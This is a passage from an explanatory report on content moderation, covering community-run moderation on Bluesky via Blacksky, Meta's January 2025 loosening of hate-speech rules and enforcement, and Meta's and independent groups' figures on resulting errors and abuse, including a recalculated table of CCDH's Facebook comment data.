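Communities can also do their own moderation. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, runs on an open system that lets independent groups build feeds and moderation services. Blacksky, which the technologist Rudy Fraser started for Black users, provides both. Its moderators can label a post as anti-Black harassment, for example, and subscribers can choose to hide posts with that label or see a warning first.

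Letting users choose which moderators to follow is one way to avoid deciding whose judgement should count when people disagree about a slur. Black users can follow moderators who accept the n-word among friends, while other users follow moderators who don't, and neither group has to impose its rule on the whole network.

Moderators who know a community should also be better at recognising its jokes and quotations. To test this, researchers could ask Blacksky's and Bluesky's moderators to judge the same posts separately, then count each group's wrongful flags and missed abuse.

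Experience on other platforms is a reason for caution about local moderators, who may share a community's prejudices as well as its knowledge. In the survey by Haimson and colleagues, more than a fifth of people who had lost content blamed another user acting as a moderator or administrator. On Nextdoor, neighbours deleted posts supporting Black Lives Matter. A trans member of a Black community could also still be in the minority there.

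A label hides harassment from Blacksky's subscribers, but other users may still see and share it unless Bluesky removes it. Blacksky's moderators also have to read the abuse to shield subscribers from it, work that a large company would otherwise pay for.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

The largest recent attempt to reduce mistakes by removing less began on 7 January 2025, when Meta changed its rules and how it enforced them. It said it would focus automatic searches on serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and rely more on user reports for less severe ones. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff", but said Meta would take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts, according to *Calling women ‘household objects’ now permitted on Facebook* (2025).

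Meta also renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and allowed more insults. According to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), the company deleted a statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and every reference to the offline violence such speech might cause. The new text explicitly allowed allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

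According to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025), users could now also compare women to household objects, call a trans or non-binary person "it", argue for excluding gay people from certain professions, and call ethnic groups "filth". On that reading, the earlier invented post "White men are filth" could stay up too, so the change may have spared some angry posts by Black users while allowing the same insult against them.

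These rule changes are separate from the effort to make fewer mistakes. A post calling trans people mentally ill used to violate the rules, so leaving it up was a false negative. The rules now allow the post, so leaving it up no longer counts as an error, although its effect on a trans reader is the same.

Meta says it made three further changes to its enforcement in the United States: it turned off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, gave other classifiers more information, and required more confidence before removing a post. The last change included higher thresholds and, in some cases, several layers of review.

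### Errors and abuse in Meta's own figures

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the next quarter, it had reduced them by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in early 2025, the lowest figure since 2018.

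Suppose a platform used to remove 100 posts, 15 of them by mistake. If it now removes 50 and the same share are correct, it makes 7.5 mistakes, half as many. If the share that are correct also rises from 85% to 91%, it makes 4.5 mistakes, 70% fewer than originally, but correct removals fall from 85 to 45.5. If people post as much abuse as before and the rules stay the same, the platform then leaves up nearly four more harmful posts for every mistake it prevents.

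Meta's later figures suggest that its precision improved, but they don't show by how much. Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of removals in December 2024 were mistakes, compared with about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram in mid-2026. The first estimate left out action against large spam attacks, and its range is wide enough to allow for anything from a small improvement to a halving of the error rate. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

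Meta measures abuse by estimating prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta reported that in early 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The company attributed the second rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Prevalence in most other categories stayed about the same.

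Those figures count only posts that break the current rules, so they exclude insults that Meta now allows. Changes in measurement also affect the trend. Meta attributed several increases in late 2025 largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the sample.

In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find more nudity on Facebook, and the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta reported overall precision of about 91% at the end of that period. This suggests that better models can catch more violations without a large increase in mistakes, but a platform-wide average could hide an increase in wrongful removals of trans users' photos.

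### What independent groups found

Six months after the changes, the women's rights group UltraViolet (2025) published a survey it ran with All Out and the LGBTQ media organisation GLAAD. More than 7,000 users of Meta's platforms took part, mostly women and LGBTQ people. Among respondents, 72% said they saw more hate against protected groups, and more than 25% said they had been targets of hate or harassment. Another question found that 77% felt less safe expressing themselves freely, which suggests that a policy meant to allow more speech can also discourage some users from speaking.

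The groups recruited people in 86 countries by email and social media, according to The Advocate. People who were angry about the changes had more reason to answer, so the percentages do not describe Meta's users in general. They also measure what people noticed after the much-publicised changes.

In a larger study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter moderation, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. It found that abusive comments tripled and violent threats quadrupled, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*.

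But the number of comments had also grown, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* attributes the growth to Meta's decision to show people more political content. Dividing the published counts by these totals gives a different result.

| Kind of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
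|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1,091 | 1,393 |

Abuse per comment rose by 28%, far less than the headline figures, and bullying did not rise. But threats and hateful comments each rose by about two-thirds or more, and the politicians targeted faced the full increase in their number.

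The study cannot separate the effect of weaker moderation from that of a new president taking office in the same month. It also used language models to classify the comments, and they were about 79% accurate. A steady error rate would not explain the increase, but the exact counts are uncertain.

CCDH predicted in early 2025 that the changes could add 277 million harmful posts a year to Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. Figures CCDH later took from Meta's reports show a smaller drop in enforcement. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Some of the drop in removals must be due to the looser rules, but relying on user reports clearly did not make up for the reduced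 searches.

The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports Meta's response that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Both findings could be true, because comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of Facebook and Meta judges them by its new rules. Ynetnews reports that many of the comments CCDH highlighted disappeared shortly before it published the study. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke even the looser rules.
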